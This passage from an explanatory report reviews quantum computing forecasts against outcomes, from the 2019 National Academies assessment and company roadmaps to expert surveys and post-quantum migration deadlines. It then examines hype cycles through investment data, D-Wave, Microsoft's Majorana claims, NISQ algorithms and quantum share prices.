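### The National Academies report of 2019

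*Quantum Computing: Progress and Prospects*, the next major American assessment, gave fewer dates. Written by a committee of the US National Academies (2019), it reviewed the field as of mid-2018. It concluded that it was too early to predict when a scalable quantum computer would exist, but called it "highly unexpected" that anyone would build one able to break RSA-2048 within ten years. About two years of that decade remain, and nobody is close to building such a machine.

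The committee reported that the community expected quantum supremacy by the early 2020s. Google announced it in October 2019, using 53 qubits with an error rate of 0.6% per two-qubit gate, although the literature had suggested that a rate of about 0.1% would be necessary. The committee also thought that machines able to produce a logical qubit better than its physical qubits were likely by the early 2020s. Google's Willow chip did this in 2024, a year or two late. The committee missed by much less than the ARDA panel, but it was looking only a few years ahead, and several companies already had chips of about the right size.

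The committee also warned that funding would probably suffer if no commercially useful application appeared by the mid to late 2020s. None has appeared, but governments are still starting large programmes such as DARPA's and the Department of Energy's.

The report also gives a way of measuring the remaining distance. Starting from a machine with 24 qubits and a 5% error rate, the committee estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take about 16 doublings of the number of qubits and nine halvings of the error rate. That works out to 1.6 million qubits with an error rate of 0.01%. Eight years later, the leading machines have improved much more in quality than in size:

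| | Physical qubits | Doublings since 2018 | Gate error | Halvings since 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed, according to the committee | 1.6 million | 16 | 0.01% | 9 |
| Willow | 105 | 2 | 0.3% | 4 |
| Helios | 98 | 2 | 0.08% | 6 |

The committee noticed that the number of qubits in superconducting machines might have started doubling every year after 2016. IBM's 1,121-qubit chip of December 2023 almost exactly matched that trend, with five and a half doublings in five and a half years. IBM then turned to smaller chips with better gates, and the chip on which Harper and colleagues ran their codes in 2026 has 120 qubits. A forecast that extrapolated only the number of qubits would have been accurate for five years and then far too high.

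The target has also changed. Gidney's 2025 design needs 900,000 qubits and tolerates an error rate of 0.1%, and Helios already has a lower error rate than that. A superconducting machine of Willow's size would still need to double its number of qubits 13 times and cut its error rate to a third.

People who had run very large engineering projects also told the committee that building a complex system takes at least eight to ten years once its design is final. In mid-2018 nobody had published a design for a large fault-tolerant quantum computer. If this rule of thumb applies to quantum computers, a design completed in 2025 would produce a working machine between 2033 and 2035 at the earliest, which is later than several companies have promised.

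### What the companies promised

Companies need their roadmaps to impress investors and customers, and each chooses its own measure of progress. The table lists some of the best-known targets.

| Company and year of the target | Target | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2020 | 127 qubits in 2021, 433 in 2022, 1,121 in 2023 | Met on time |
| IBM, 2022 | More than 4,000 qubits in 2025 | Dropped |
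| Honeywell, now part of Quantinuum, 2020 | Quantum volume to rise tenfold a year for five years | Met in 2025 |
| Quantinuum, 2024 | Helios in 2025, a fully fault-tolerant machine by 2030 | Helios met on time, the rest still open |
| IonQ, 2020 | 64 "algorithmic qubits" in 2025, 1,024 in 2028 | First part met, under a new definition |
| Google, 2021 | A million physical qubits and a commercial machine by 2029 | Open, with chips of about 100 qubits |
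| PsiQuantum, 2024 | A fault-tolerant machine in Brisbane by the end of 2027 | Open |

IBM is the clearest example of hitting one target and changing the next. It delivered three chips in three years, each within weeks of the date it had given. In 2022 it planned to follow them in 2025 with Kookaburra, three linked chips with 4,158 qubits in total. It later dropped this plan and gave the name to a different processor, designed to test error correction and due in 2026. The change was probably sensible, because thousands of qubits with high error rates can't run a long program. But the targets IBM had met were for qubit count, which turned out to matter less than gate quality.

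IBM now states its goals in logical qubits. In its 2025 roadmap, it promises Starling, a machine with 200 logical qubits that can run 100 million gates, in 2029, and Blue Jay, with 2,000 logical qubits and a billion gates, in 2033. Babbush and colleagues estimated that breaking a 256-bit elliptic-curve key takes about 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates. Blue Jay might therefore be able to break such a key, depending on which gates IBM is counting, though IBM does not present it as a codebreaking machine.

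Honeywell promised to increase its machines' quantum volume tenfold every year for five years. Its first machine had a quantum volume of 64, so the target was 6.4 million, which Quantinuum passed in 2025. The promise sounded more ambitious than it was, because quantum volume doubles with each added qubit, so reaching the target meant going from 6 qubits to 23, or between three and four more a year. It was still a difficult engineering achievement, since every added qubit and layer brings more gates that can fail.

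IonQ, which builds trapped-ion machines, set targets in its 2020 roadmap for "algorithmic qubits" and later redefined the term. In 2020 it defined the number of algorithmic qubits, for machines without error correction, as the exponent in the quantum volume, so a machine with a quantum volume of 2²³ would have 23. In 2022 it switched to a score based on a set of small application programs. It announced a score of 64 in September 2025, on schedule, but under the 2020 definition that target meant a quantum volume of 2⁶⁴. By then IonQ had published another roadmap, in which it promised two million physical qubits in 2030.

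Google has changed its target less openly. According to Strategic Finance's *Google Commercial Quantum by 2029*, the company said in 2021 that it expected to have a commercial quantum computer by 2029 and was working towards a room-sized, error-corrected machine with a million physical qubits. In February 2025, Issues in Science and Technology's *Google Foresees Earlier Use of Quantum Computing* reported that Google had brought forward its date for commercial use and now expected it within five years. That means by early 2030, which is no earlier than the date Google gave in 2021. The newer projection is about uses, such as better batteries and new drugs, which might need fewer than a million qubits. The number of qubits on Google's chips doubled once between 2019 and 2024, from 53 to 105. To reach a million by the end of 2029, it would have to double more than four times a year.

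PsiQuantum, which computes with photons, has the fewest intermediate results to check. Around 2020 it was aiming to have a machine by the middle of the decade. In 2024 it agreed with the Australian government to have one running in Brisbane by the end of 2027. The results it published in 2025 were measurements of individual photonic components.

Companies have usually delivered their next chip on time when they set the date one to three years ahead. Their record on error-corrected machines is much shorter. Infleqtion has already replaced a 2026 target for logical qubits that correct errors with a target for a larger number of logical qubits that only detect errors. Most other companies' dates for error-corrected machines fall between 2027 and 2033.

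### Extrapolating the records

In *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, Sevilla and Riedel (2020) tried to base their forecast on a trend line rather than opinion. They collected physical qubit counts for 52 machines from 2003 to the first half of 2020, and average two-qubit gate error rates for 40 of them. The forecast uses 39 data points from superconducting machines, starting in 2007.

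They needed one number that combines size and quality, so they asked how many logical qubits a machine could support if it used the surface code. They called the answer the number of generalized logical qubits, because it can be a fraction:

generalized logical qubits = N / [1 + 4 × log(√10 × p / p_L) / log(p_th / p)]²

Here N is the number of physical qubits, p is the two-qubit gate error rate, p_th is the threshold (set at 1%), and p_L is the logical error rate the computation can tolerate (set at 10⁻¹⁸). The expression in square brackets comes from the surface code's error formula and equals 2d − 1, where d is the code distance needed to reach p_L. The assumed version of the code takes (2d − 1)² physical qubits per logical qubit. With p at 0.1%, the two base-10 logarithms are 15.5 and 1, so the bracket is 1 + 62 = 63 and each logical qubit takes 63², or 3,969, physical qubits. The formula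 has no meaning for machines with error rates above the threshold, and only 12 machines in the data had a defined score.

Twelve points, most of them close to the threshold, were too few for a reliable trend. Sevilla and Riedel therefore extrapolated size and error rate separately and combined them afterwards:

1. From the 39 data points, keep only those that set a new record for the number of qubits. Separately, keep those that set a new record for the lowest error rate.
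2. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of each set of records against time, which assumes that both quantities improve by a constant percentage each year.
3. Extend both lines into the future, put the two values for each date into the formula, and note when the result passes 1 and when it passes 4,100.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times, each time drawing 39 points at random from the data with replacement, so that some machines appear more than once and others not at all. The spread of the resulting dates gives the uncertainty.

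A score of 1 stood for proof-of-concept fault tolerance, and 4,100 for breaking RSA-2048. These were the results:

| Milestone | 5% chance by | Median | 95% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept fault tolerance (score of 1) | early 2026 | early 2030 | early 2033 |
| Breaking RSA-2048 (score of 4,100) | mid-2039 | early 2050 | mid-2058 |

Sevilla and Riedel considered the model optimistic and described its output as a rough upper limit on the speed of progress. The model uses only the best values reported, and the records for size and quality may belong to different machines. They found that, across all types of hardware, machines with more qubits tended to have higher error rates than others of the same period, though the evidence was weaker for superconducting machines alone. They also doubted that error rates could keep falling exponentially.

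The model has other weaknesses. A typical random draw contained only 11 record-setting machines for size and six for error rate. Leaving out the data from before 2014 made the forecast much earlier. When the model was tested by predicting recent years hidden from it, one result in ten fell outside the 90% range, as expected, but these forecasts extended at most four years ahead. The researchers acknowledged that their own beliefs did not exactly match the model's probabilities.

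### Checking the model in 2026

The first of the model's dates has now passed, and the formula makes it easy to score today's machines:

| Machine | Physical qubits | Gate error | Physical qubits per logical qubit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's 2019 chip | 53 | 0.6% | 87,000 | 0.0006 |
| Willow | 105 | 0.3% | 15,200 | 0.007 |
| Helios | 98 | 0.08% | 3,270 | 0.03 |

No machine is near a score of 1. Helios would need more than 30 times as many ions to reach it, and the forecast was for superconducting machines, so Helios does not strictly count. By the formal definition, the model's forecast of a less than 5% chance of fault tolerance before 2026 was right.

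But the milestone was called proof-of-concept fault tolerance, and many people would say that laboratories have already shown the main part of it. Willow's logical qubit outlasted its physical qubits in 2024, and on Helios the logical error rate fell about twelvefold with each step in code distance. The formula excludes these results because it covers only logical qubits good enough for a computation of about a trillion steps. Showing that error correction works takes far fewer qubits than building one logical qubit of that quality. However, Willow stored a logical qubit but did not compute with it, so under a strict reading, one could say that superconducting hardware had missed even the looser version of the milestone.

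Estimates of progress in the score depend on which 2019 figure is used. Sevilla and Riedel put that year's record at 0.0063, which would make Willow hardly an improvement. However, a 53-qubit machine would need an error rate of about 0.2% to earn that score, and Google's chip had an error rate of 0.6% in the supremacy experiment. Starting from the lower score in the table, superconducting machines improved about elevenfold in five years. At that pace they would reach a score of 1 in about 2035, a little after the end of the model's range, but this trend is weak because it rests on only two data points. According to Quantum Frontiers, superconducting devices from IBM and Google with more than 100 qubits were approaching an error rate of 0.1% by late 2025. A 120-qubit machine with that rate would already score 0.03.

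The forecast for RSA-2048 relied on a qubit requirement that is now outdated. At an error rate of 0.1%, a score of 4,100 takes about 16 million physical qubits. That was reasonable in 2020, given Gidney and Ekerå's 2019 estimate of 20 million. Gidney's 2025 design needs 0.9 million at the same error rate, about one eighteenth of the forecast's figure. It uses about a third as many logical qubits and about a sixth as many physical qubits for each.

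On the scale used in Sevilla and Riedel's model, Gidney's machine scores about 226. Interpolating between the model's dates for scores of 1 and 4,100 moves the median for breaking RSA-2048 from 2050 to about 2043, and the date for a 5% chance from 2039 to about 2035. If the 100,000-qubit design by Webster and colleagues proves practical, the median moves to about 2038. These figures are rough, but they show how much the forecast depended on extrapolating the hardware while leaving algorithms and error-correcting codes as they were in 2020. The algorithms and codes have since improved faster than the hardware has grown.

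### Asking the experts

Since 2019 the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian organisation that studies financial risk, has surveyed quantum computing experts about when a machine will be able to break RSA-2048. Sevilla and Riedel report that five of the 22 experts in the first group (22.7%) thought this likely or highly likely by 2030, and eleven (50%) thought so by 2035.

The latest edition, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (Mosca and Piani, 2025), came out in March 2026 and draws on estimates from 26 experts. They put the chance of a cryptographically relevant quantum computer at 28–49% within ten years and 51–70% within fifteen. Each expert chose from a list of probability bands, and the two ends of each range come from reading those bands pessimistically or optimistically, so the ranges do not measure how much the experts disagree.

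Mosca and Piani write that the timeline has accelerated since previous reports. The average probability that experts gave a codebreaking machine within ten years rose from 19–34% in the 2024 edition to 28–49% in the newest, which covers the period to about 2035. Part of the rise is automatic, because each year's ten-year window ends a year later, but one extra year probably doesn't explain a jump of this size. The change since 2019 is less clear, because half of the experts surveyed that year already thought such a machine likely by 2035. The 2019 figure is a share of experts and the newest is an average probability, but together they give little sign that experts now expect the machine sooner.

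These numbers may be unreliable for several reasons. With 26 people, one expert who moves from 10% to 90% raises the average by three percentage points. The group also changes from year to year, so a shift may only reflect who answered. People who have spent their careers on quantum computers know the obstacles best, but they also believed in the technology enough to work on it, and many of them benefit when others expect it soon. Mosca and Piani both work for evolutionQ, a company that Mosca co-founded and that sells protection against quantum attacks. None of this proves that the estimates are too high, and the experts can consider things that a trend line omits, such as better algorithms and new funding.

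The surveyed experts give a probability of 51–70% for around 2040, while Sevilla and Riedel's original model gives little more than 5%. Updating the model for Gidney's design closes some of the gap by moving its median to about 2043. Company roadmaps are more optimistic than the survey or the model. IonQ's roadmap, taken literally, implies a single machine by 2030 with more than enough physical qubits to break RSA-2048.

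The first real test of the surveys comes in 2030, the date by which five experts in the 2019 survey considered a codebreaking machine likely. For them to be right, somebody would have to go from about a hundred good qubits to at least tens of thousands, and probably hundreds of thousands, in four years.

### Deadlines for replacing the ciphers

Two important planning dates moved earlier in 2026, and news coverage often presents both as if they were predictions. In March, Google set a 2029 deadline for moving its own systems to post-quantum cryptography, ciphers that run on ordinary computers and are designed to resist quantum attack. Google's *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear* attributes the date to progress in hardware and error correction and to lower estimates of the resources needed for factoring. *Google Just Drew a Line in the Sand* (2026) contrasts it with the schedule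 of NIST, the US standards agency, which plans to discourage the older ciphers from 2030 and disallow them from 2035.

In June, President Trump signed an executive order on quantum-resistant encryption. It covers "high value assets" and "high impact systems", where a failure would do severe damage (Federal Register, 2026). These must use post-quantum methods for key establishment, the step in which two computers agree on a secret key, by the end of 2030, and for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, by the end of 2031. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, summarises the order more broadly, as moving the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. *The Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation*, from the law firm Wiley, points out that agencies have some flexibility in deciding which systems count as high-value. In October, NIST published guidance on which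 systems to convert first, as Coker (2026) reports in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*.

National security systems are exempt from the order. They follow the National Security Agency (NSA) schedule, which requires new purchases to use quantum-resistant ciphers from January 1, 2027.

Forecasters estimate when a codebreaking machine will probably exist, whereas people setting a migration deadline must decide when the risk of not being ready becomes unacceptable. That decision also depends on how long the data must stay secret and how long it takes to replace the encryption. The secrecy period matters because an adversary can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once a machine exists, a danger that the executive order mentions. Mosca proposed a simple rule years ago that if the two periods together are longer than the time until the machine arrives,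 some secrets will get out.

If an agency's medical or diplomatic records must stay secret for 15 years and it stops using the old ciphers at the end of 2030, the last record it sends with them must be safe until the end of 2045. That deadline is early enough only if a codebreaking machine before 2046 is very unlikely. Sevilla and Riedel's original model, the most pessimistic of the forecasts above about hardware progress, gives a 5% chance of such a machine by 2039 and a higher chance by 2045. If a leak would cost fifty times as much as converting the system early, even a 2% chance is enough to justify converting it, so people who disagree tenfold about the probability of a machine by 2040 can agree on the same deadline.

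This reasoning also suggests why signatures have a later date. Encrypted secrets are at risk from the day someone records them, because a quantum computer could later decrypt them. Recording a signed message gives an adversary nothing until such a computer exists, and even then the adversary can use it only to forge signatures that people still trust.

In 2019, the National Academies committee considered a codebreaking quantum computer highly unexpected within a decade. It still urged people to prepare new ciphers, because the danger was great enough to warrant it even if the machine was more than ten years away. OODA Loop's *Quantum Computing That Can Crack Modern Encryption More Than a Decade Away* quotes this advice but presents the committee's judgement as a certainty, stating that such computers "will not be developed for at least another 10 years".

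A deadline can still suggest something about what its author expects. Google, which builds quantum computers, is unlikely to have chosen a 2029 deadline if it thought a codebreaking machine was impossible before 2050. But The Quantum Insider's *Google Shortens Timeline for Quantum-Safe Encryption Transition* (2026) notes that Google presented the date as a way to create clarity and urgency and did not tie it to a technical milestone. The executive order gives no date for a quantum computer. Deadlines can also move for reasons unrelated to quantum hardware. The NSA called for a faster transition in December 2026 partly because of new mathematical work on attacking the replacement ciphers.

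## Has the field gone through cycles of hype, and what drove them?

In the 1990s, the consultancy Gartner popularised the "hype cycle", a curve in which expectations for a new technology shoot up after an early success, crash when the first products disappoint, and recover slowly as people learn what the technology can do. Shares in quantum computing companies have boomed and crashed more than once. Investment in the field has followed the curve much less closely. It levelled off after its first boom and then tripled.

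### Investment by year

Zabelin and Allaway (2026), in *Bit by Qubit*, count the venture capital that quantum computing companies have raised, using data from their employer, PitchBook:

| Year | Venture capital ($ million) | Deals |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 103 | 10 |
| 2017 | 243 | 22 |
| 2018 | 145 | 35 |
| 2019 | 393 | 47 |
| 2020 | 532 | 52 |
| 2021 | 1,146 | 71 |
| 2022 | 1,123 | 86 |
| 2023 | 997 | 100 |
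| 2024 | 1,269 | 96 |
| 2025 | 3,928 | 125 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,170 | 60 |

The boom of 2021 looks like the start of a hype cycle, but there is little sign of the crash that would be expected to follow. Investment doubled that year, and IonQ went public by merging with a listed shell company, as Rigetti and D-Wave did in 2022. Venture capital in 2023 was only 13% below its 2021 level, and the number of deals was still rising. Two rounds, for PsiQuantum and Quantinuum, made up almost half of the 2025 total, but even without them 2025 would have beaten 2024 by about 65%.

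Other counts show a deeper trough or a higher peak. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, which covers quantum technology as a whole, reports a 40% fall in 2023. For 2025, the industry association QED-C counted $4.9 billion of venture capital across all quantum technologies, according to SRI's *A banner year for quantum*. McKinsey's *Quantum investment surge* puts private investment in quantum start-ups that year at about $12.3 billion, three times PitchBook's figure, but McKinsey's total also includes money from capital markets.

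Figures for individual investors can also be misleading. Fortune (2026) lists BlackRock, with $1.7 billion, and Nvidia, with $1.6 billion, as the top investors by capital deployed. PitchBook attributes about $1.6 billion to each of three more investors. The five totals add up to about $8.1 billion, compared with $11 billion raised by the whole industry since 2016. PitchBook probably credits each investor with the full value of every round it joined.

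Public funding doesn't show a trough. Zabelin and Allaway report that governments' new commitments rose from about $1.2 billion in 2019 to $4.9 billion in 2024 and $10.2 billion in 2025. However, $7.4 billion of the 2025 figure comes from a single multiyear Japanese plan, and without it, commitments would have fallen that year. Chinese totals are even less certain. Reports in 2017 put funding for a new national laboratory in Hefei at up to $10 billion, but confirmed spending on its first phase is closer to $1 billion.

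Publication counts can also show where attention is going. Riverlane, which sells error-correction technology, counted 120 peer-reviewed papers on error-correcting codes in the first ten months of 2025, compared with 36 in all of 2024. The count covers only one branch of the field, and papers that took years to finish can't have been a response to that year's investment boom.

### D-Wave

In February 2007 the Canadian company D-Wave demonstrated Orion, a 16-qubit superconducting machine, by using it to search for molecules, plan a seating chart and solve a Sudoku. The blog post *Quantum Computer History* (2007) quotes the company's description of Orion as an accelerator for an NP-complete problem. D-Wave said the machine could help with any application that required solving such problems.

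Orion was a quantum annealer, which can't run Shor's algorithm. It looks for the lowest-energy arrangement of a set of tiny magnets, each pointing up or down. If three magnets are all neighbours and the energy is lower when neighbours point in opposite directions, at least one pair has to point the same way. With 100 magnets and a mixture of such rules, there are 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements to consider. The annealer starts its qubits in a superposition of all the arrangements, then gradually turns up the interactions that represent the problem. If it does this slowly enough and nothing disturbs the qubits, they end in the lowest-energy arrangement. But for hard problems, the time required may grow exponentially with the number of magnets.

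*The Economist* reported that quantum computers could solve NP-complete problems in "one shot". Vazirani accused the magazine of setting a new standard for sloppy science journalism, in a letter that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reprinted in *The Vazmeister enters the fray*. Aaronson also wrote to complain. In *The Orion Quantum Computer Anti-Hype FAQ*, he said that a quantum computer could try every solution and find the right one in a heartbeat only if the heart was "beating exponentially slowly".

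Aaronson was fairly mild about D-Wave at first. He explains in *D-Wave* that he became harsher partly because he had twice asked its founder, Geordie Rose, for evidence of the claimed speed-up and never received any. He didn't think the people there were frauds, but he called the company "pretty much a red-flag factory". In 2011 D-Wave published evidence of quantum effects in eight qubits. In *Quantum-Effect-Demonstrating Beef*, Aaronson welcomed this as a real experiment but stood by his earlier criticism. After seeing a 128-qubit machine, he also withdrew his remark that the 2007 Orion was no more useful for computing than a roast-beef sandwich. He wrote in *My visit to D-Wave* that the remaining question was whether the new machine was ever more useful than a laptop.

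The results of speed tests on D-Wave's machine depended on the classical program it was compared with. In 2013 Catherine McGeoch and Cong Wang found the machine about 3,600 times faster than a commercial program on one type of problem, but specialists soon wrote classical code that could compete with it. In 2014 Troyer, then at ETH Zurich, and colleagues ran random problems on a 503-qubit machine and on well-optimised classical code. They measured how the running times grew with the size of the problem and found no quantum speed-up.

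The largest reported speed-up came in December 2015, when Google researchers found that a D-Wave machine was 100 million times faster than simulated annealing, a classical method that makes random changes and accepts bad ones less and less often. They had designed the problems so that clusters of magnets had to flip together, which simulated annealing does very badly. A different classical program, by Alex Selby, flips many magnets at once and performed at least as well as the quantum machine. In *Google, D-Wave, and the case of the factor-10^8 speedup for WHAT?*, Aaronson complained that popular accounts had presented the result as a speed-up over ordinary chips in general.

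D-Wave's March 2025 claim was narrower and better supported. Andrew King and colleagues at the company used its Advantage2 machine to simulate disordered magnets whose interactions changed over 7 to 40 billionths of a second. This was a physics simulation, so the machine didn't have to find the best arrangement. The results agreed with classical calculations on systems small enough to check, and D-Wave estimated that a leading supercomputer would need nearly a million years to simulate the largest ones.

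Two groups challenged the estimate almost immediately. *Dynamics of disordered quantum systems with two- and three-dimensional tensor networks* (2025) used belief propagation, the method that had worked on IBM's 2023 experiment. According to the review *Quantum Advantage* (2026), the computation required for some types of system grew only in proportion to the number of magnets, as long as the annealing time stayed fixed. *Challenging the Quantum Advantage Frontier with Large-Scale Classical Simulations of Annealing Dynamics* (Mauron and Carleo, 2025) reached an accuracy similar to the quantum machine's with a method that requires only polynomially growing computation. D-Wave's researchers replied in *Comment on* (2025) that the first paper was a significant advance, with lower errors than their machine in some cases, but that it only narrowed the range of problems for which their claim held.

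The dispute is unresolved. Wladislaw Krinitsin and Markus Schmitt found a flaw in an earlier version of one set of classical simulations, which *Numerical simulation of D-Wave's quantum advantage experiment with time-dependent variational Monte Carlo* (2026) acknowledges. Neither outcome will vindicate the claims of 2007, because simulating a magnet faster than a supercomputer doesn't show that an annealer can schedule deliveries faster.

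### Microsoft's Majorana programme

Microsoft hopes to build physical qubits that need much less error correction. Its design uses Majorana zero modes, electronic states that theory predicts at the two ends of certain superconducting wires. The two ends would jointly store information in whether the wire holds an even or odd number of electrons. A disturbance at only one end could not reveal or change this information, so the hardware would suppress errors. However, nobody has yet shown that these states exist in the wires.

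In 2018 a team under Leo Kouwenhoven, who worked for Microsoft at Delft University of Technology, reported strong evidence of a Majorana mode in *Nature*. Such a mode should make the electrical conductance at the end of the wire rise to a fixed value and stay there while the experimenter varies other settings, and the paper showed this plateau. Sergey Frolov and Vincent Mourik then obtained more of the data and found that the paper had left out measurements that didn't fit. When the team plotted the full range, too many points missed the predicted value. The team retracted the paper in March 2021 and apologised for "insufficient scientific rigour". Outside experts who reviewed the case found no fabrication and thought the team had been carried away by excitement.

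In February 2025 Microsoft announced Majorana 1, which it called the first processor powered by topological qubits. It had placed eight on a chip designed to hold a million, and promised useful machines in "years, not decades". The accompanying *Nature* paper claimed much less. It described a fast measurement of whether a wire held an even or odd number of electrons, with an error of about 1%, and said that this alone could not show whether the states in the wire were topological. Ordinary states in a disordered wire can produce a similar signal. *Nature*'s editors added a note to the published referee reports saying that the results were not evidence of Majorana zero modes and that they were publishing the paper for its device design.

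Henry Legg, a physicist at the University of St Andrews, criticised the test Microsoft used to decide which wires were suitable, because he found that the same wire could pass or fail depending on the range of data the analyst included. Microsoft defended the test. Nayak, who leads the hardware work, said the team had made and measured a qubit in the year since it submitted the *Nature* paper. He showed new data to a packed session of the American Physical Society that March, but many physicists there found the crucial signal hard to distinguish from noise.

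That July Microsoft reported that its device kept one kind of information for 12.4 milliseconds and a complementary kind for 14.5 microseconds. A qubit needs both, so the shorter time is the limit, and it is about a sixth of the lifetime of a typical physical qubit on Willow. The protection should improve in longer and cleaner wires, so this result doesn't rule out the design, but the device doesn't yet have the advantage that would justify the approach. In June 2026 Zabelin and Allaway still placed topological qubits among the technologies at an earlier stage of development. Microsoft is nevertheless in the last stage of DARPA's programme, where government testers can examine evidence that outsiders haven't seen.

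The gap between announcement and evidence was wider at Microsoft than at D-Wave, which had built machines that returned answers. Funding did not collapse after the 2021 retraction, because Microsoft could pay for the programme from its other businesses.

### The NISQ years

Preskill introduced the term NISQ in *Quantum Computing in the NISQ era and beyond* (2018). He expected machines with 50 to a few hundred noisy qubits to be useful for studying physics and possibly for other things. He warned that a 100-qubit machine would not change the world right away, and that noise would probably limit programs to about a thousand gates. Many companies adopted his term but emphasized the other possible uses more than he had.

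Most of the hope rested on variational algorithms, which divide the work between a quantum and an ordinary computer. To estimate the energy of a molecule, the quantum computer prepares a trial state using gates with adjustable angles. Experimenters measure the state's energy, an ordinary computer chooses new angles, and the cycle repeats until the energy stops falling. Because the quantum programs are short, researchers hoped they would finish before errors ruined them. The quantum approximate optimization algorithm (QAOA) applies a similar method to scheduling and routing.

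Measuring the energy turned out to take a great many runs. Chemists usually want it to within about 0.0016 hartree, the atomic unit of energy. If single readings scatter by one hartree, averaging them to that precision takes about 390,000 runs, and the optimizer may need thousands of such averages. Noise increases the number of runs further. If each gate fails 0.5% of the time, a program with 1,000 gates runs without error only 0.7% of the time. Error mitigation can recover the right average from the noisy results, but because the signal is about 150 times weaker, it takes about 22,000 times as many runs. At 2,000 gates, the factor is about 500 million.

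The optimizer can also fail to find the right angles. In 2018 Jarrod McClean and colleagues at Google showed that for broad families of circuits, the effect of almost any change in the angles shrinks exponentially as qubits are added. They called the resulting flat regions barren plateaus. Marco Cerezo and colleagues later found that many of the circuits known to avoid the plateaus have so much structure that ordinary computers can simulate them.

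QAOA had an early success that didn't last. In December 2014 Edward Farhi and colleagues proved that, for one type of problem, it guaranteed a solution closer to the best possible than any known classical method did. Within months, ten computer scientists published a classical algorithm with a better guarantee.

In December 2025, according to Quantum Frontiers, Preskill still saw "limited commercial value" in NISQ machines, but he was more interested in their scientific uses than he had been a few years earlier. Teams using Quantinuum and Google machines had simulated electrons moving on a 6 × 6 grid, with more than 4,000 two-qubit gates in some programs. Their results differed from those of approximate classical methods, and one team argued that the quantum results were more trustworthy. Such simulations are close to what Preskill had hoped for in 2018, but far from designing drugs or planning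 delivery routes. Preskill also said that AI running on ordinary computers might solve many of the same problems first, though for now it has too little data to learn from.

Some business surveys are much more positive. S&P Global (2026) reports that chief executives of quantum computing companies say their machines are already delivering value in optimization. McKinsey (2026) counts more than 300 organizations working with quantum companies. But a company may pay for access to learn, so having many customers doesn't show that quantum machines beat ordinary computers at anything those customers need.

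### Huang's remark and the share prices

On January 7, 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told analysts that 15 years was an early estimate for the arrival of very useful quantum computers, 30 years was a late one, and many people would believe 20. The next day, Rigetti's shares fell by about 45%, IonQ's by 39% and D-Wave's by 36%.

Huang had given no new technical information, and his range was not unusual among forecasts. But the shares had risen several-fold in the previous two months, and the profits that could justify their price were far in the future. If investors discount future profits at 10% a year, a five-year delay across the industry reduces their present value by 38%, which is roughly how far the shares fell after his remark.

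In March Huang invited quantum executives to explain at an Nvidia event why he was wrong, and said he had been surprised to learn that quantum companies were publicly traded. In June he said quantum computing was reaching an inflection point and could solve interesting problems in the coming years. Nvidia invested in Quantinuum, PsiQuantum and QuEra that autumn. By then it stood to gain from optimism about the field, and it also sells the processors that many laboratories use for decoding and simulation.

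The shares recovered and reached new highs in 2025, then fell again in 2026. Moadel (2026), in *D-Wave Just Crashed 43% in a Month*, gives prices for November 25. The revenues are for the third quarter:

| Company | Share price | Change since January | Quarterly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| IonQ | $22.02 | −51% | $173.8 million |
| Quantum Computing Inc. | $4.22 | −59% | $9.5 million |
| Rigetti | $7.40 | −67% | $1.4 million |
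| D-Wave | $6.45 | −75% | $4.5 million |

Quantinuum sold shares at $60 each in June 2026. They fell below that price on their second day of trading, according to *Der Börsengang von QUANTINUUM war nur mäßig erfolgreich* (2026), and stood at $27.74 in late November (InTickers' *Quantinuum Inc. (QNT) Stock Analysis*). Between those dates, the company's Helios machine produced some of the best published error-correction results.

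Much of the movement in quantum share prices had little to do with quantum computing. In September the shares fell because investors expected higher interest rates, which make distant profits worth less today; Moadel (2026), in *Quantum Stocks Fall as Rate-Hike Odds Climb*, found that nothing the companies had done caused the fall. On November 5 IonQ dropped about 13% during a sell-off in technology shares. When Huang returned to Nvidia on November 23 after briefly resigning, quantum shares jumped, and the next day D-Wave lost 9% (Moadel (2026), in *D-Wave Declines 9% as Quantum Stocks Reverse Monday's Surge*). The boom and bust in quantum shares was largely that of speculative technology shares in general.

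### Who gains from optimism

A company that needs ten more years of research has to raise money several times before it has much to sell. Physics World describes the resulting dilemma, in which firms must avoid hype but sound optimistic enough to keep investment coming. Ars Technica's *Sooner than expected?* (2026) reports that quantum news usually picks up towards the end of the year, when companies want to show that they have met their targets. A press release can also claim more than the research paper behind it, because referees check only the paper.

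Governments worry about falling behind each other. Zabelin and Allaway note that China's latest five-year plan ranks quantum technology first among future industries, ahead of AI, and that recent programmes in several countries increasingly promise commercial results instead of basic research. An official who announces a large programme gets credit for the total at once, although the money may arrive over many years. In 2026 the US Commerce Department's announcement of $2 billion in grants also lifted quantum shares, according to Consulting.us' *Quantum computing reaches commercial turning point, McKinsey report finds*.

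Universities compete for the same grants, and a discovery in a leading journal helps a laboratory far more than a careful negative result. The Majorana paper of 2018 shows the danger of these incentives, because the researchers had good reasons to want the plateau to be real. Consultancies have a simpler interest, since a company persuaded to act may well hire one. McKinsey, for example, tells companies that they can no longer "wait and see".

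Companies that sell replacement ciphers benefit from fear of quantum computers in the same way, even when they had no part in spreading it. In October 2024, news stories reported that Chinese researchers had used a D-Wave machine to attack "military-grade" encryption. The team had factored a 22-bit number, which a laptop can do instantly by trying about 300 primes. The companies' advice to replace old ciphers can still be right, because it doesn't depend on this experiment.

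### Did the hype pay for progress?

This hardware is expensive, and start-ups such as QuEra and PsiQuantum could hardly have paid for it from sales. Private money also let companies pursue several types of qubit at once, which was valuable when nobody knew which would work. Even D-Wave, after years of poor evidence for its claims, built machines that physicists now find hard to simulate.

But the timing doesn't support the strongest version of this argument. Google paid for Willow from its own budget and had its results in 2024, before venture capital tripled. Helios was running by November 2025, the month Quantinuum closed its largest private round. Both results came before the biggest investments and probably helped to attract them. DARPA's staged programme also shows that funders can support this research without taking companies' promotional claims at face value.

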